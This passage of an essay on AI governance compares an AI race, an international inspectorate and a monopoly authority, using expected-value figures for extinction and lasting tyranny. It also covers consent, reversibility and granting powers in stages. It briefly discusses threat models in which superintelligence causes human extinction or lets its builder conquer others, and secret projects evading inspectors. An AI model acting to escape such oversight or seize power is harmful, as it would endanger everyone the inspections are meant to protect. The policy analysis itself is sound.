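People who disagree about whether tyranny is worse than extinction could still agree on the inspectorate here. The monopoly would be best only if v were above one-third. But this agreement depends on inspections working, and they would prevent less if better algorithms let developers build superintelligence on ordinary computers.

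### Whose tyranny, and whose consent

An American official might regard Chinese domination of the world as tyranny and American domination as acceptable, while a Chinese official might think the reverse. Suppose a race has a 5 per cent chance of ending in each. Both officials would put u at 5 per cent, but a Brazilian who feared both powers would put it at 10 per cent. If all three set v at −1 and agreed on the other numbers, the officials would prefer the race and the Brazilian would prefer the authority. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues represents this partiality as enmity. Both officials also overlook the possibility that a victorious government would oppress its own citizens.

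The victims of a lasting tyranny might not all be human. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI systems could deserve moral consideration and that a state might exploit them without protecting them. Someone who takes this seriously could count a future as a tyranny even if its human citizens were free and content.

Governments do not usually base their decisions on humanity's interests. Ord observes that a country that pays to reduce existential risk shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Britain has about 1 per cent of the world's people, so a British government that cared only about its own citizens would count about a hundredth of the benefit but all of its own costs. A US government would count about a twentieth of the benefit, and a Chinese government about a fifth. A government could therefore accept every number in the formula and still refuse to give up a national lead.

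The comparison also ignores how an authority comes to power. Suppose two authorities have the same q and t, but one was approved by elected parliaments and the other was imposed by nuclear ultimatum. The formula gives both the same value, although the second wrongs the people it coerces, even if it later governs well. Coercion may also make members more likely to cheat, and that effect should be counted in q and t. But the coercion would still wrong them even if every member obeyed.

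A race endangers billions of people who never agreed to it, so requiring everyone's consent before creating an authority is not neutral. If one reckless government can veto the authority, it decides for all of them. Nobody can ask future generations for their consent, but Ord suggests giving them representatives, perhaps with reserved seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. These representatives could object to a permanent charter on behalf of the people who would live under it, though they would have to guess what those people would want.

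### Keeping options open

When the numbers are this uncertain, one reasonable rule is to prefer reversible choices. Ord argues that humanity has little experience of managing a planet and that its descendants may understand much more. He thinks this reasoning applies even to people who suspect that the future will be bad on balance, because finding out whether they are right would be very valuable. The rule counts against both extinction and an entrenched authority.

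The right to dissolve an authority can change whether it is worth creating. Suppose v is −1 and the authority is equally likely to be safe, with a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, or dangerous, with a 25 per cent chance, so that the average remains 15 per cent. A safe authority has an expected value of 0.82 and a dangerous one 0.42. Committing permanently to an authority without knowing which kind it is would therefore be worth 0.62, compared with 0.70 for a race. But if members could always recognise a dangerous authority in time and return to the race, creating the authority would be worth 0.76. Creating it would still be better than racing if they managed to dissolve a dangerous authority more than four times in seven.

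Keeping options open can take a long time, but anyone concerned with the very distant future loses very little by waiting. Galaxies are moving out of humanity's reach as the universe expands, and *The Precipice* puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. Fifty years of waiting would therefore lose one part in 100 million, while reducing the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 100,000 times as much. This calculation leaves out everyone who would die during the delay for lack of a new medicine, and it assumes that the delay eventually ends.

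The rule fails if the technology arrives before governments have decided what to do. Developers keep working while governments put off creating an authority, so waiting can close off options. If superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, a five-year study of the options has a 41 per cent chance of finishing too late. At 20 per cent a year, the chance is 67 per cent. Superintelligence could by then have caused human extinction, or let whoever built it conquer everyone else and decide which options they keep.

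An authority's members can lose their options in the same way if, before they are allowed to dissolve it, its director acquires machines that could replace human guards.

### Granting powers in stages

Governments could also grant an authority its powers in stages, using the formula to compare each stage with the one before. In the table of three arrangements, moving from a race to an inspectorate cuts the risk of extinction by 6 points and raises the risk of tyranny by 1 point, so it is worthwhile unless v is below −5. Moving on to a monopoly cuts the risk of extinction by another 6 points but raises the risk of tyranny by 9, so governments that set v at 0 should stop at inspections.

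The members might later learn that secret projects were evading the inspectors, and that the chance of extinction was still 20 per cent. Creating a monopoly would then cut the chance of extinction by 12 points and raise the chance of tyranny by the same 9 points as before, so the members would have a reason to do so. They would also know by then how the inspectorate had treated them, which should affect their estimate of t.

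Some measures hardly need to wait for evidence, because they lower the chance of extinction without giving anyone much more power. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if governments agreed on nothing else, since it would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. 80,000 Hours suggests better protective equipment against pandemics, and research into which dangers national governments could handle without a global body. Such a measure is worth taking at any value of v if it leaves the danger of tyranny unchanged, but a method of controlling AI could also help a dictator control it.

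Granting authority in stages works badly when evidence of danger arrives together with the technology. Huemer thinks people ignore existential dangers that do not look imminent, and that by the time one does, it will be too late to stop. Ord argues that visible failures usually create the political will to reform, but an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from it. Suppose inspectors see the first clear sign of danger a year before superintelligence arrives, and governments need three years to negotiate a power to shut projects down. The inspectors could report the danger, but superintelligence would arrive before anyone had the power to stop it.

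Governments could agree in advance that a particular warning sign would automatically give the authority its next power. But officials who wanted the power might then exaggerate the sign. For a dormant surveillance system, Bostrom suggests requiring approval by several independent parties. The same safeguard would make this harder here, but it would also use up some of the time the agreement was meant to save. The less warning governments expect, the more power they would have to grant before anyone could see how the authority used it.
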